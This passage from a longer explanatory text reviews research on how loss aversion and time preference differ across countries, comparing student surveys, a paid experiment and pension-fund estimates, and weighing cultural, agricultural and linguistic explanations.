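The estimates are also imprecise. At the 5% significance level, λ was higher than in the United States in 13 of the other 29 countries and lower in none. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Nicaragua and the United States runs from 0.7 to 1.8, so the exact order of the countries with the highest estimates is unreliable. The samples were small (61 students in Australia, 84 in Brazil and 204 in China) and usually came from one university. They also differed in makeup, since 96% of the Brazilian students and none of the Cambodians studied economics, and the Saudi sample was all male.

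### Which λ?

The choice of formula for loss aversion (λ) can change results, such as whether women are more loss averse than men. An earlier analysis of data from 30 countries used four common definitions of λ and reached no clear conclusion on this question, so Georgalos (2024) re-examined it with the same data in *Gender effects for loss aversion*.

Whether men or women in the experiment were more loss averse depends on the definition. On average, men would risk up to €11.36 to win €20, and women up to €10.75. Dividing the win by the acceptable loss gives 1.76 for men and 1.86 for women, which makes women more loss averse. But women were also more cautious about gambles that offered only gains. If the value of money need not rise in proportion to the amount, and people treat a 50% chance as exactly 50%, a €20 win is worth 16.18 units to men and 14.77 to women, and the acceptable losses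 are worth 11.55 and 11.17 units. The ratio is then 1.40 for men and 1.32 for women, which makes men more loss averse. A third definition, which allows for distorted probabilities but assumes the same distortion for wins and losses, also makes men more loss averse. A fourth, which allows the distortions to differ as l'Haridon and Vieider do, shows no clear difference.

The currency problem from the earlier coin-flip example also appears in these data. If gains and losses follow separate power curves, the same answers give a λ of 2.36 when the amounts are fractions of the largest prize, 1.01 when they are in euros and 0.48 when they are in Thai baht. The students therefore appear strongly loss averse, neutral or loss seeking, depending on the unit. l'Haridon and Vieider avoided this problem by using a straight line instead, with an exponential curve as a check.

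Countries differ in how people treat gambles that offer only gains, just as men and women do. Whether those differences are counted in λ, the measure of loss aversion, depends on how λ is defined. The definition also matters within a single study. *Looming Large or Seeming Small* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey of a general population in which the median λ ranged from 0.12 to 4.47 depending on the formula.

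### Students and everyone else

Chapman and colleagues' own results suggest that students may also be unrepresentative of their countries. The researchers offered a representative sample of 1,000 American adults a coin flip that would win them $10 or lose them $12, an average loss of $1. If value is linear in money and people weight both chances equally, only someone with a λ below 10/12, or about 0.83, should accept it. Chapman and colleagues call such people loss tolerant, meaning that they give losses less weight than equal gains.

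In the representative sample, 60% accepted the flip, compared with 28% of 437 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. The researchers asked 87 experts to predict the results. The experts predicted 31% for the students, which was nearly right, but only 30% for the general population.

Because a single gamble can mislead, Chapman and colleagues also used a longer series of paid choices, in which a computer picked each question based on the person's earlier answers. In three measurements on representative samples totaling 3,000 people, 47% to 57% were loss tolerant, compared with 16% to 32% of students. A general fondness for gambling does not explain why people accepted the losing coin flip. Only 39% of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a certain $5.90, although the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. Among students, 49% preferred the gamble.

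Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to have gambled recently, and they held a larger share of their assets in stocks. Rieger's finding across countries was in the same direction.

These results matter for comparisons between countries because INTRA and the 30-country experiment both relied on students. There is no strong reason to expect the American gap between students and the public to be the same everywhere, since students are a much more select group in Ethiopia than in the United States. If the gap were the same, student samples would still rank countries correctly, but they would misestimate the level of loss aversion in each.

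l'Haridon and Vieider did consider this problem. They point to an experiment with a representative sample of rural Ethiopians, whose attitudes to risk resembled those of the Ethiopian students. That is reassuring about risk-taking in general, but it is not a separate test of λ. The link with ability is also unsettled. In the American samples, people with higher cognitive ability were more loss averse, while in the 30-country experiment students with better grades were slightly less so. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence in which direction a student sample errs.

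The largest loss offered in the 30-country experiment was also only €20, the same as the possible win, so the experiment could not distinguish a student who would risk €25 to win €20 from one who would stop at €20. Chapman and colleagues argue that a study can find much loss tolerance only if it offers gambles that lose money on average. INTRA's open question allowed such gambles, since a student could name a win smaller than the loss.

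### What pension funds reveal

Xie and colleagues avoided student samples by inferring loss aversion from real investments. They used OECD statistics on the portfolios of pension funds in 31 countries from 2004 to 2015, including a few non-members such as Pakistan and Brazil. Funds in Hong Kong held 53% of their money in shares, while those in the Czech Republic held 3%.

A fund manager who cares a lot about losses should want a high return before holding an asset whose value often falls. Xie and colleagues turned this idea into an equation for each of three kinds of risky asset: shares, bonds, and other investments such as property. Leaving out some detail, it is

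extra return over cash = risk aversion × v × (share of the portfolio)^(v − 1) × (λ × average shortfall − average surplus)

A shortfall here is a year in which the asset returned less than its average, and a surplus is a year in which it returned more. Three kinds of asset give three equations, enough to solve for λ, risk aversion, and how much the manager distorts probabilities. The researchers had to choose v, which describes how the value of gains and losses curves. Their main results use 1.1.

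With v at 1.1, the portfolio has little influence on the result. A fund with 50% of its money in shares differs from one with 10% by a factor of only about 1.17 (5^0.1) in the equation, so λ depends mostly on what the assets earned in each country. Xie and colleagues also tried larger values of v, up to 2, where the portfolio share counts in full. The average λ rose to 2.32, but the comparison with other studies changed little.

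In the main results λ averaged 1.74, with a standard deviation of 0.64. Some values are implausibly low. Iceland's was −0.11, which would mean that its fund managers enjoyed losses, while Greece's was 0.33, Brazil's 0.60 and Hungary's 0.93. Xie and colleagues attribute these values mainly to poor returns on risky assets compared with cash, which earned more than 8% a year in Brazil and Iceland. A manager who bought Greek shares before the country's debt crisis probably expected them to do well, but the equation uses the returns that followed, so the manager appears indifferent to losses.

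Pension funds also follow government investment rules. Where the law requires a fund to hold mostly bonds, its portfolio reflects the law more than anyone's preferences. Still, pension fund data cover large decisions that professionals make with real money, and neither student survey does.

### A replication that leaves λ out

In an international test of prospect theory, 4,098 people in 19 countries answered 17 hypothetical questions in 13 languages. The questions were nearly the same as those Kahneman and Tversky used in 1979. Kai Ruggeri led the project, as well as the 61-country survey of time preference. According to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, the researchers replicated 90% of the theory's main contrasts, although some effects were weaker than in 1979.

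Despite that title, the study does not measure λ. None of its questions mixed gains and losses in one gamble, so the answers do not depend on λ. In one question, for example, people imagine that they have $1,000 and choose between a 50% chance of doubling it and a certain extra $500, neither of which can lose them money. The announcement also describes loss aversion as a preference for small guaranteed outcomes over larger risky ones, but that is risk aversion, and a person can be very risk averse with a λ of exactly 1. The project is good evidence that people in many countries respond to gains, losses and small probabilities in the ways the theory predicts, but it cannot show whether Chileans mind losing money more than Norwegians do.

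### Comparing the rankings

The table compares the three sources of country estimates. For the 30-country experiment, the average and standard deviation come from the country values in the supplement.

| | INTRA | l'Haridon and Vieider | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Students, hypothetically | Students, for real money | Pension funds |
| Countries | 53 | 30 | 31 |
| Average λ | 2.0 | 1.98 | 1.74 |
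| Standard deviation between countries | 0.38 (25 countries) | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| λ and national income | Little connection | Higher in poorer countries | Higher in richer countries |

The averages are close to each other and to the meta-analysis, but the studies can still rank countries quite differently. Xie and colleagues compared their ranking with INTRA's for the 25 countries that had usable values in both, and found a rank correlation of 0.44. This moderate agreement is encouraging because the methods are so different, with one using students' choices about coin flips and the other using pension portfolios. Still, the two rankings share only about a fifth of their variation. The comparison leaves out Iceland, Greece, Brazil and Hungary, either because INTRA had no figure for them or because the pension-fund estimate made no sense. Without such countries, the pension-fund average rises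 from 1.74 to 1.97, so part of the close match with INTRA's 2.01 comes from the selection.

The 30-country experiment and INTRA rank regions differently. INTRA's students were most loss averse in Eastern Europe and least in Africa, but in the experiment λ averaged 2.33 in Nigeria, Ethiopia and South Africa and 1.75 in Russia, Poland and the Czech Republic. The different definitions of λ explain only part of this. Applying INTRA's simple ratio to the experiment's results narrows the gap to about 2.0 against 1.8, but the African average is still higher. Each average is based on only three countries, and the two studies did not cover all the same countries, so the reversal could partly reflect which countries took part. The response format may also have contributed, because INTRA's students had to come up with an amount, while the experiment's participants chose from a list.

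The three studies also found three different results for national income, as the last row of the table shows. Xie and colleagues compared mostly rich countries, while the 30-country experiment included Ethiopia, Cambodia and Nicaragua, so both could be right within the range of incomes they covered. If so, λ would be high in the poorest countries, fall as income rises, and then rise again among the richest, a pattern neither team proposed.

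The loss-aversion studies, unlike the patience surveys, don't yet agree on which countries are most and least loss averse, so an explanation that fits INTRA's ranking well may fit the 30-country experiment badly.

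## The view that national values explain the differences

Wang and colleagues, who ran the INTRA survey, attribute part of the difference between countries to the values people grow up with. For loss aversion, they used psychological research to predict which of Hofstede's dimensions should raise λ, then checked those predictions against their students' answers. Because these predictions can be wrong, their view is easier to test than a general claim that culture matters.

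### Why values might affect preferences

If Hofstede is right that children absorb their basic values before the age of about ten, people hold those values long before they have to choose between saving for a pension and buying a car. Values therefore plausibly shape preferences more than the reverse. It is less obvious how a value such as individualism could make someone more averse to losing $25.

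One explanation is that countries differ in who bears the loss when a gamble fails. In *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, Hsee and Weber (1999) offered 99 students in Chicago and 110 in Shanghai choices such as $400 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000. They used the same numbers in dollars and yuan because students in both cities spent about 300 units of their currency a month, excluding rent and tuition. On an index from 1 (always cautious) to 8 (always gambling), the Chinese students averaged 4.23 and the Americans 3.41. Both groups predicted that Americans would take more risks.

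Hsee and Weber explain the result with what they call the cushion hypothesis. In a collectivist society, people belong to close-knit groups, and relatives and close friends help with money when someone is in trouble. A bad outcome then costs the gambler less, so the same gamble looks less risky. In an individualistic society, people have fewer others to fall back on, so they are more careful with money.

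If family support explains the difference, it should disappear in choices where relatives can't help. In a second study, Hsee and Weber gave 66 students in Ohio and 65 in Shanghai three kinds of choice: a savings account or a stock, a safe or a provocative essay topic, and a headache drug with a certain or an uncertain effect. On a four-point index, the Chinese students took more risk with the investment (2.63 against 2.26), but the two groups scored nearly the same on the essay (2.42 and 2.34) and identically on the drug (2.36). The Chinese students also named more people they could ask for money (6.5 on average against 3.4), but about the same number they could ask for emotional support.

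When Hsee and Weber controlled for the number of people who could help with money, the t-statistic for the effect of nationality on investment choices fell from 2.97 to 1.76, which is no longer statistically significant. The effect shrank but did not disappear, and 131 students are too few to say how much of it such help explains. Hsee and Weber also cite their own later work, in which American students rated the same financial gambles as riskier than Chinese students did. In that work, Chinese proverbs also contained more risk-seeking advice than American ones, which suggests that the difference is old.

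None of these choices mixed gains with losses, so they don't measure λ, and applying the cushion hypothesis to loss aversion goes beyond them. Suppose a man gives losses twice the weight of gains, and his relatives would cover a quarter of anything he lost. A $25 loss then costs him $18.75, so he will accept the coin flip if he can win $37.50. INTRA's method would give him a λ of 1.5. A man who weighs losses the same way but has no such relatives would ask for $50 and get a λ of 2.

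This argument holds only if families share losses more than winnings. If the first man's relatives also expected a quarter of anything he won, he would have to win $50 to keep $37.50, and his λ would be back at 2. Hsee and Weber asked their students about help in hard times but not about having to share good fortune, so their data don't test this part of the argument.

Wang and colleagues also draw on research about emotion. Loss aversion comes partly from how unpleasant losing feels, so people who are better at calming that feeling should give losses less weight. In an experiment that Xie and colleagues cite, thinking like a trader reduced loss aversion. If cultures teach children to handle disappointment in different ways, adults should differ in λ even if nobody would cover their losses.

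Xie and colleagues set out how this could apply to each of four dimensions:

- People in individualistic countries tend to be overconfident, so a loss surprises and disappoints them more. They may also be less practised at coping with failure, whereas collectivist cultures encourage people to support each other and set moderate goals.
- In masculine countries, which prize achievement and material success, losing money is a kind of personal defeat.
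- High power distance can leave people feeling helpless, and people who feel powerless try harder to avoid losses.
- Where uncertainty avoidance is high, people are uncomfortable with any outcome they can't foresee, and may be more sensitive to losses as a result.

The argument is weakest for uncertainty avoidance. Someone who dislikes uncertainty should also avoid gambles that offer only gains, which would be general risk aversion rather than loss aversion. INTRA's ratio reflects both, so it should have had a good chance of correlating with uncertainty avoidance.

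The same ideas lead to different predictions for time preference. Later payments are less certain than immediate ones, so people who dislike uncertainty should discount every later payment, however distant. This should lower β without changing δ. Countries with a long-term orientation value thrift and perseverance, so their people should be more willing to wait and have a high δ. The cushion hypothesis implies that people in individualist countries are more impatient, since people in collectivist countries can more easily borrow from relatives and so have less need of money today.

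### Hofstede scores and patience

In the 2011 working paper, Wang and colleagues tested these ideas with regressions, which estimate how much each variable contributes when the others stay the same. A regression's R² is the share of the variation in the answers that all its variables together account for. For the choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month, R² was 7.2% without any cultural variables. Adding the Hofstede scores and then indicators for clusters of culturally similar countries raised it to 10.9%. For present bias, it rose from 9.2% to 12.2%.

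These gains of 3.7 and 3.0 percentage points are best compared with the variation between countries, because a variable that describes a country can't explain why two students in the same country answer differently. In the surveys with broader samples, only about 14% to 20% of the variation in patience was between countries, before any correction for noise. If INTRA is similar, the gain from the cultural variables on the waiting question was roughly a fifth to a quarter of the most that country-level variables could explain.

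The order in which variables enter a regression also affects the figure. Rich countries tend to be individualistic, with a correlation of 0.66 in the 30 countries that Xie and colleagues analysed. National income and individualism therefore explain some of the same differences, and the regression attributes that overlap to whichever variable goes in first. If income goes in first, a gain of 3.7 points may understate the role of values. The cluster indicators have the opposite effect, because they pick up everything that neighbouring countries have in common, including their banks and laws.

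As predicted, students in countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance discount the near future especially steeply. Wang and colleagues reported this in the 2009 version of their paper, with 45 countries, and again in the 2016 article, with 53. All of these papers use the same survey as it grew, so they aren't independent confirmations. The result also fits more than one explanation, since doubt about being paid lowers β too, and living with unreliable institutions may lead people to dislike uncertainty.

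The results for long-term orientation are harder to interpret. Students in countries with a high score were more likely to wait for the $3,800, as expected. But in the matching questions they had a lower β and a lower δ, which means less patience.

The results for individualism are similarly mixed. Students in individualistic countries were more likely to wait for the $3,800, which goes against the cushion hypothesis, but they also had more present bias, as the hypothesis implies.

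These two results are hard to reconcile in the β-δ model. The choice is between money this month and money next month, so β discounts the $3,800 in full, while δ discounts it for only one month. Take the student from the earlier example, with a β of 0.61 and a δ of 0.81, and assume that the formula also works for delays shorter than a year. The $3,800 is worth 0.61 × 0.81^(1/12) × 3,800, or about $2,280, to her, so she should take the $3,400. She would wait only if her β were at least 0.91. Raising δ from 0.81 to 0.95 would increase the value of the later payment by only about 1.3%. A national value that lowers β should therefore reduce waiting, even if it also raises δ.

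The results most likely conflict because the two kinds of question measure slightly different things. People need some sense of compound interest to name a fair amount for ten years' time, but not to choose between two sums a month apart. Choice questions also predicted real behaviour better in the study by Hardisty and colleagues, which is a reason to give the waiting results more weight. If the waiting results are the better guide, long-term orientation goes with patience, as Hofstede's theory would suggest, and so does individualism, contrary to the cushion hypothesis.

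Wang and colleagues also emphasize national values in their 2016 article. They report that individualism and long-term orientation predict a stronger tendency to wait, and that Hofstede's dimensions still help predict it after they control for GDP, inflation and economic growth. They also find that, among countries of similar wealth, the tendency to wait is related to innovation, environmental protection, credit ratings and body mass index. This is good evidence that the waiting question measures a real difference between countries, but it doesn't show where that difference came from.

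In the 2009 version, students with high loss aversion also tended to discount the future more. This would make sense if giving up money today feels like a loss that next year's gain has to outweigh. In that case, a national value that raises loss aversion should also reduce patience, and the higher present bias in individualistic countries could be partly a by-product of loss aversion. This would not explain why people in the same countries are more willing to wait.

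A further problem for all these regressions is that values might depend on preferences. A country full of patient people may come to praise thrift, and its long-term orientation score would then be a result of patience. To get around this, Wang and colleagues also used blood types and religion as instruments, meaning variables that are related to a country's values and can affect its people's preferences only through those values. Blood group B doesn't make anyone impatient, but the people of countries with a similar mix of blood groups often have related ancestors. Since parents pass on values along with genes, a country's mix of blood groups gives some information about its values.

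One regression predicts each country's cultural scores from its blood groups and religions. A second regression relates the students' preferences to these predicted scores instead of the actual ones. Since being patient can't change a population's blood groups, a link in the second regression can't come from patience shaping values. Religion is a more doubtful instrument, because a religion's teaching about saving or debt could affect patience without changing a Hofstede score.

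### Hofstede scores and loss aversion

The INTRA results for loss aversion fit the theory better. Wang and colleagues found that individualism, power distance and masculinity all go with a higher λ, as they had predicted. Uncertainty avoidance mattered less, and macroeconomic variables had a much weaker connection with loss aversion.

The weak link between λ and national income does not rule out an effect of culture. Individualism is usually high in rich countries and power distance in poor ones, so if both raise λ, their effects largely offset each other as income rises. The same pattern makes the estimates fragile, because a regression can separate the two effects only by relying on countries that break the pattern, such as France, which scores high on both dimensions.

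Women in the survey tended to be more loss averse than men, but this doesn't conflict with the finding that masculine countries have a higher λ. Hofstede's masculinity dimension describes what a society rewards, and both men and women can learn to fear losing in a society that admires winners.

Religion is another sign of inherited culture. Wang and colleagues report that loss aversion is related to the distribution of major religions, with a higher λ in countries where more people are Orthodox Christians. Georgia alone could account for much of this relation. It is mostly Orthodox, and its λ of about 7.5 is so far above the average of 2.0 that it can substantially change a correlation across 53 countries.

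Orthodox countries are also mostly in Eastern Europe, the region with the highest λ in the survey. Wang and Rieger returned to this region in a 2022 article with Schaewitz on the lasting effects of communism. According to *How culture and institutions shape risk and time preferences*, a summary from WHU, the German business school where Wang works, impatience and high loss aversion seem firmly embedded among Eastern Europeans, and political and economic reforms will probably not change them soon. Attitudes to gambles that offer only gains or only losses may converge with Western Europe's more quickly. If impatience and loss aversion are cultural, one would expect them to persist. But l'Haridon and Vieider found no unusual loss aversion in the region, so the high loss aversion found there may depend on how researchers measure it.

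The INTRA team's *Risk Preferences Around the World*, which uses the same 53 countries, also links individualism and uncertainty avoidance to how people treat gambles in general. Some of the connection between individualism and INTRA's λ could therefore be a connection between individualism and general caution.

### Tests within countries

L'Haridon and Vieider tested the same idea on individual students. At the end of their paid experiment, they asked participants to rate their agreement with statements about values on a five-point scale. One statement on masculinity was that a professional career matters more for men than for women, and one on individualism was that people should sacrifice their own interests for their group. They then estimated whether students with different values also had different attitudes to risk. They included an indicator for each country to remove differences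 between national averages, so the test compares students only with others from the same country.

Of the four dimensions, only masculinity had a clear relation to λ, with each extra point on its scale going with a λ about 0.013 higher. At that rate, the gap in λ between German and Nicaraguan students would correspond to a difference of more than 100 points, which is probably far more than the scale allows. L'Haridon and Vieider describe the effects of culture in their data as weak to nonexistent, and say this surprised them.

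Even the result for masculinity may have little to do with losses. Students with higher masculinity scores were also more optimistic in the gambles that offered only gains or only losses. The published estimates imply that, for each extra point, a student gives about 0.5% more weight to an even chance of winning and about 0.3% less to an even chance of losing. Both changes make a mixed gamble more attractive, and the 0.7% to 0.8% increase in λ offsets them almost exactly. A student with a high masculinity score would risk about as much on a coin flip for €20 as other students. If loss aversion were measured with INTRA's ratio, its relation to masculinity would nearly disappear.

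The experiment may have missed effects of the other dimensions. The estimate for individualism is 0.005 with a standard error of 0.005, so the true effect could be zero or slightly larger than the one for masculinity. Short attitude scales are also noisy, which makes the estimated effects smaller. Students at one university probably differ less in their values than the population does, which makes any effect harder to detect.

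L'Haridon and Vieider also compared religions within countries. Orthodox students had a λ 0.26 higher than Protestants, in the same direction as Wang and colleagues found across countries, but the margin of error runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Jewish students had a λ 0.36 higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. L'Haridon and Vieider suggest that family income, which they couldn't separate from religion, could explain this. One advantage of comparing religions rather than values is that most people get their religion from their upbringing, so their attitudes to risk are unlikely to have determined it, except perhaps among atheists.

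### Tests with pension funds

Xie and colleagues also compared countries, as the INTRA team did, but inferred loss aversion (λ) from pension fund portfolios. They related it to four Hofstede dimensions and GDP per person in 30 countries, leaving out Iceland because its λ was negative. Only individualism had a statistically significant effect. In the regression with all the variables, a country scoring 50 points higher on individualism has a λ about 30% higher. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 66%. The estimates for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance were negative, the opposite of what the theory implies, but not significant.

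The finding depends on an assumption about v, the number that describes how the value of gains and losses curves. The calculation below uses the regressions that include only individualism and GDP per person.

| Assumed v | Extra λ for 50 more points of individualism | Estimate divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 29% | 2.8 |
| 1.25 | 23% | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 2.2 |
| 2.0 | 2% | 0.3 |

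Xie and colleagues conclude from these regressions that individualism raises loss aversion whatever the value of v. But at a v of 2, individualism has no detectable effect, and GDP per person, which had no significant effect alongside individualism at a v of 1.1, becomes significant. This matters because, at a v of 1.1, λ mostly reflects what the assets earned. Brazil, Turkey and Pakistan all score fairly low on individualism and have a λ of 1.2 or less, largely because cash paid between 9% and 12% a year there. So the link may reflect interest rates from 2004 to 2015 more than how people in collectivist countries feel about losing money. Greece is another doubtful case, but Xie and colleagues report that leaving it out doesn't change their main results.

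Pension funds' portfolios are also related to their countries' Hofstede scores, and this comparison doesn't require an estimate of λ. For every additional 10 points of uncertainty avoidance, a country's pension funds hold about 3 percentage points less in shares and 3 more in bonds. For every additional 10 points of individualism, they hold about 2 points less in bonds and nearly 4 more in other investments such as property and hedge funds. The second pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that individualism raises loss aversion, because loss-averse investors should prefer bonds. Xie and colleagues' equation can still give individualist countries a high λ if their risky assets earned so much that a fund without loss aversion would have bought even more of them.

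### Why the tests disagree

The table compares the results for loss aversion.

| Dimension | Wang and colleagues: students in 53 countries | l'Haridon and Vieider: students compared within 30 countries | Xie and colleagues: pension funds in 30 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Higher λ | No clear link | Higher λ |
| Power distance | Higher λ | No clear link | No clear link |
| Masculinity | Higher λ | Higher λ | No clear link |
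| Uncertainty avoidance | Weaker link | No clear link | No clear link |

No dimension has a clear link with λ in all three studies. Each team asked a different question, so the results shouldn't be read as one success and two failed replications.

The largest difference between the studies is that some compare countries and others compare individuals. Suppose loss aversion (λ) averages 2.5 in an individualistic country and 1.5 in a collectivist one, but within each country a person's own values make no difference to it. Comparing the two countries would link individualism to greater loss aversion. Comparing individuals within each country, as l'Haridon and Vieider did, would show no link. Both results would be correct. Hofstede's warning against applying national scores to individuals is about this kind of case.

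The cushion hypothesis is an example of how this could happen. Whether a student's relatives would cover her losses depends on them and on local custom, and hardly at all on whether she thinks people should make sacrifices for their group. A Chinese student with individualistic opinions can still turn to her uncles. So if the cushion explains the differences between countries, l'Haridon and Vieider had little chance of detecting it by asking about opinions. They would have needed to count the people each student could ask for money, as Hsee and Weber did.

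Their test bears more directly on the argument from emotion. If people mind losses more because they have learned to compete, or to see failure as their own fault, those who hold these attitudes more strongly should be more loss averse than others in the same country. The weak results within countries count against this argument, although noisy scales and the similarity of the students sampled could have hidden a modest effect.

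The different definitions of λ also matter. If individualism makes people more careful with money in general, as the cushion hypothesis implies, INTRA's λ will rise with individualism, but l'Haridon and Vieider's need not, because it leaves out general caution. The pension-fund λ also depends on market returns and on the decisions of professionals who may not share the average citizen's values.

Comparisons of two countries also give conflicting results. In *Chinese are more loss averse than British*, participants imagined that the computer they had in mind was unavailable and chose between two others. When the unavailable computer was a cheap, basic model, both alternatives cost more, and the price difference between them affected Chinese participants more than British ones. This goes against the INTRA result, because Britain is far more individualistic than China on Hofstede's scale. Yet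 in the 30-country experiment, Chinese students would risk about €11.10 for an even chance of winning €20, and British students only €8.90, which makes the British more loss averse. Shoppers get something in return for a higher price, whereas people who lose a coin flip get nothing. People in the two countries may well feel differently about one of these losses and much the same about the other.

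## The view that the differences are inherited from the distant past

Hofstede's dimensions describe what people in a country value now, but not how they came to value it. Some economists have looked for the origins of these values hundreds or thousands of years back, in the crops people's ancestors could grow, the grammar of their language, and the order in which early human populations split up. They have tried to explain time preference with all three, and attitudes to risk with the last. There is much less work of this kind on loss aversion.

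### Farming

Planting a field means eating less now to eat more after the harvest. *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (Galor and Özak, 2016) argues that where this sacrifice brought large harvests, patient people prospered, had more children and taught them to wait. Their descendants should then be more patient today, even if they have never farmed.

In Galor and Özak's model, adults live through two working periods and can neither store food nor borrow it. Someone who hunts or herds gets the same amount, R0, in each period. Someone who plants has only 1 unit to live on in the first period but harvests a larger amount, R1, in the second. The value of an amount is its logarithm, so extra food matters less to people who already have plenty. Suppose R0 is 1.1 and R1 is 1.3. With δ as the weight on the second half of adult life (not on next year, as in the surveys), the two lives are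 worth

hunting: ln 1.1 + δ × ln 1.1

planting: ln 1 + δ × ln 1.3

Since ln 1 is zero, planting is better for anyone whose δ is above ln 1.1/(ln 1.3 − ln 1.1), or about 0.57. If a better crop raises the harvest to 1.4, the threshold falls to 0.40 and more people plant.

In the model, people with more food in the second period raise more children, so planters have about 18% more children than hunters (1.3/1.1). If planters start out as 10% of the population and their children also plant, they make up about 76% of it after 20 generations. Galor and Özak add that planters learn patience from good harvests and pass it on. In the long run, average patience depends only on how much planting yields, not on how patient people were to begin with. Children could inherit patience through genes or upbringing. Galor and Özak think the time since 1500 was probably too short for much genetic change but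 long enough for cultural change.

To test the theory, Galor and Özak used estimates by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization of what each crop could yield in the local climate, with few inputs and only rain for water. They avoided actual harvests because patient farmers may look after their fields better, so patience itself could affect the measure. The estimates cover squares of land of about 100 square kilometres. They converted tonnes into calories, picked the best available crop in each square and averaged the results by country. With the crops available before 1500, the average country could produce 7.2 million kilocalories per hectare per year, enough to feed about ten people. Countries ranged from 0.5 to 18 million, with a standard deviation of 3.2 million.

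Good farmland could go together with other things that encourage patience, such as easy access to trade. Patient people may also have moved to good land. Galor and Özak address both problems by using the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1500. Suppose two European districts could each get 6 million kilocalories from their best old crop, and maize could yield 9 million in one but only 5 million in the other. Potential yield rises by 3 million in the first district and stays the same in the second, because farmers there would keep the old crop. Galor and Özak argue that, among places with equal yields before 1500, luck determined which ones gained. Nobody in earlier centuries could have chosen land for its suitability for a crop from another continent.

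They compared 87 countries, allowing for continent, latitude, terrain, the length of the growing season and the date when farming began. A country with a pre-1500 yield one standard deviation higher scores about 9 points higher on Hofstede's long-term orientation scale, which runs from 0 to 100. A gain in yield after 1500 that is one standard deviation larger adds about 10 points. In the Old World, where far fewer people descend from later immigrants, the figures are 15 and 11 points.

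Galor and Özak also replaced the yields of each country's own land with those of the places its people's ancestors came from. For Australia, these are mainly European yields. The estimate for pre-1500 yield rose to about 11 points, and when they entered both measures together, only ancestral yield still predicted long-term orientation. This is good evidence that the effect comes at least partly from something people carry with them when they move, and not only from the land they live on.

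Countries whose ancestors took up agriculture about 2,350 years earlier score 4 to 7 points lower on long-term orientation, which seems to conflict with the idea that farming teaches patience. Galor and Özak point out that early farming also brought early states, whose taxes on the harvest made planting less rewarding. This is possible, but the result would be stronger support for a theory that had predicted a negative effect in advance.

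A more serious limitation is that Galor and Özak explain people's stated values and self-reported behavior, not discount rates measured from choices between payments. In the INTRA survey, long-term orientation had only a mixed relation to such choices. Galor and Özak also tested their theory on 217,953 respondents to the World Values Survey, counting people as long-term oriented if they named thrift as an important quality for children. Falk and colleagues found that answers to this question were almost unrelated to GPS patience. A one-standard-deviation increase in pre-1500 yield raised the share naming thrift by about 3 percentage points. The effect was about a tenth as large when Galor and Özak compared only people in the same country. They attribute the smaller effect to migration between regions, and they still found a link within countries when they compared regional averages instead.

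Other researchers have started to use the farming account to explain other behaviour. Roy, Gupta and Tourky (2022), in *The Impact of Long–Term Orientation Traits on Pandemic Fatigue Behavior*, use the Columbian Exchange to study how people coped with the COVID-19 pandemic. Their study does not independently repeat the original tests.

### Language

A German forecasting rain can say "Es regnet morgen" ("it rains tomorrow"), while an English speaker has to say "it will rain tomorrow". *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (Chen 2011; final version 2013) proposes that when a language requires people to mark the future grammatically, the future feels further away to them. People value a reward less when it feels distant, so speakers of such languages should save less.

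He sorted languages by whether speakers must use a future form in predictions, such as "it will be cold tomorrow". English, French and Spanish require one, which linguists call strong future-time reference. German, Dutch and Finnish do not, and have weak future-time reference. Finns use the same verb form for "today is cold" and "tomorrow is cold".

Chen used World Values Survey data on savings from 79 countries. He compared people born in the same country who matched on income, education, age, sex, marital status, number of children and religion, but who spoke different kinds of language at home, such as German (weak-future) and French (strong-future) speakers in Switzerland. The odds that a strong-future speaker had saved that year were 0.70 times those of a matched weak-future speaker. Chen describes this as a 30% difference in the likelihood of saving, but the difference in probability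 is smaller. If 50 of 100 German speakers saved, the estimate implies that about 41 of 100 similar French speakers did.

He found the same pattern in other behaviour. In a survey of retired households in 13 European countries, weak-future speakers had accumulated about €170,000 more by retirement and were 24% less likely to have smoked heavily. Among OECD countries, those with weak-future languages saved about 6% more of GDP each year.

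Matching by country removes differences in inflation, tax law and national banks, but not differences between the communities that speak each language, which often have separate towns, schools and histories. Chen tried to rule out such differences by using the World Values Survey question about thrift. Speakers of the two kinds of language were about equally likely to call thrift important, and controlling for their answers hardly changed the estimate. He concluded that language affects saving through a channel separate from conscious values. But if the thrift question measures patience poorly, as the comparison with the GPS suggests, this check is too weak to rule out a cultural difference.

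Related languages cause another problem. German, Dutch and Swedish have weak futures partly because they descend from a common ancestor, and their speakers inherited other habits along with the grammar. Counting them as separate cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When Chen and two linguists allowed for how languages are related, the correlation between weak futures and saving generally became weaker, and under the strictest tests it was no longer statistically significant (Roberts, Winters and Chen 2015, *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*).

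Experiments avoid some of these difficulties, but their results conflict. Sutter and colleagues offered primary school children, in a city split about evenly between German and Italian speakers, a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. The German speakers were more likely to wait, as Chen would predict. But *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior* (2023) points out that the children may also have differed in culture, as in Chen's data. It presents its own experiments as evidence that language does have a causal effect.

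Another design varies the wording within one language. Chinese speakers can refer to the future with or without a future marker, so researchers randomly assigned participants from Singapore and Taiwan to one wording or the other. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Understanding the Psychological Impact of Different Grammaticalizations*, a 2020 review, reports that the wording had no statistically significant effect on participants' choices between earlier and later rewards.

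Research on English and Dutch casts doubt on the mechanism. *Not When But Whether* (2023) found that future tenses express high certainty rather than distance in time. "The money will arrive" sounds more dependable than "the money may arrive". Having to use the future tense should therefore make people discount less, the opposite of what Chen proposed. In *Language and economic behaviour* (2025), Robertson, Roberts and colleagues tested this by measuring how much individual English and Dutch speakers used the future tense and how steeply they discounted, and found that using the future tense leads to less discounting.

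English speakers also use more words for low certainty, such as "may" and "might", than Dutch speakers do. If grammar affects saving at all, it may do so by making future payments sound doubtful. The evidence for a causal effect of the future tense is now weak. Language could still be a useful marker of descent, because families pass on their language along with much else.
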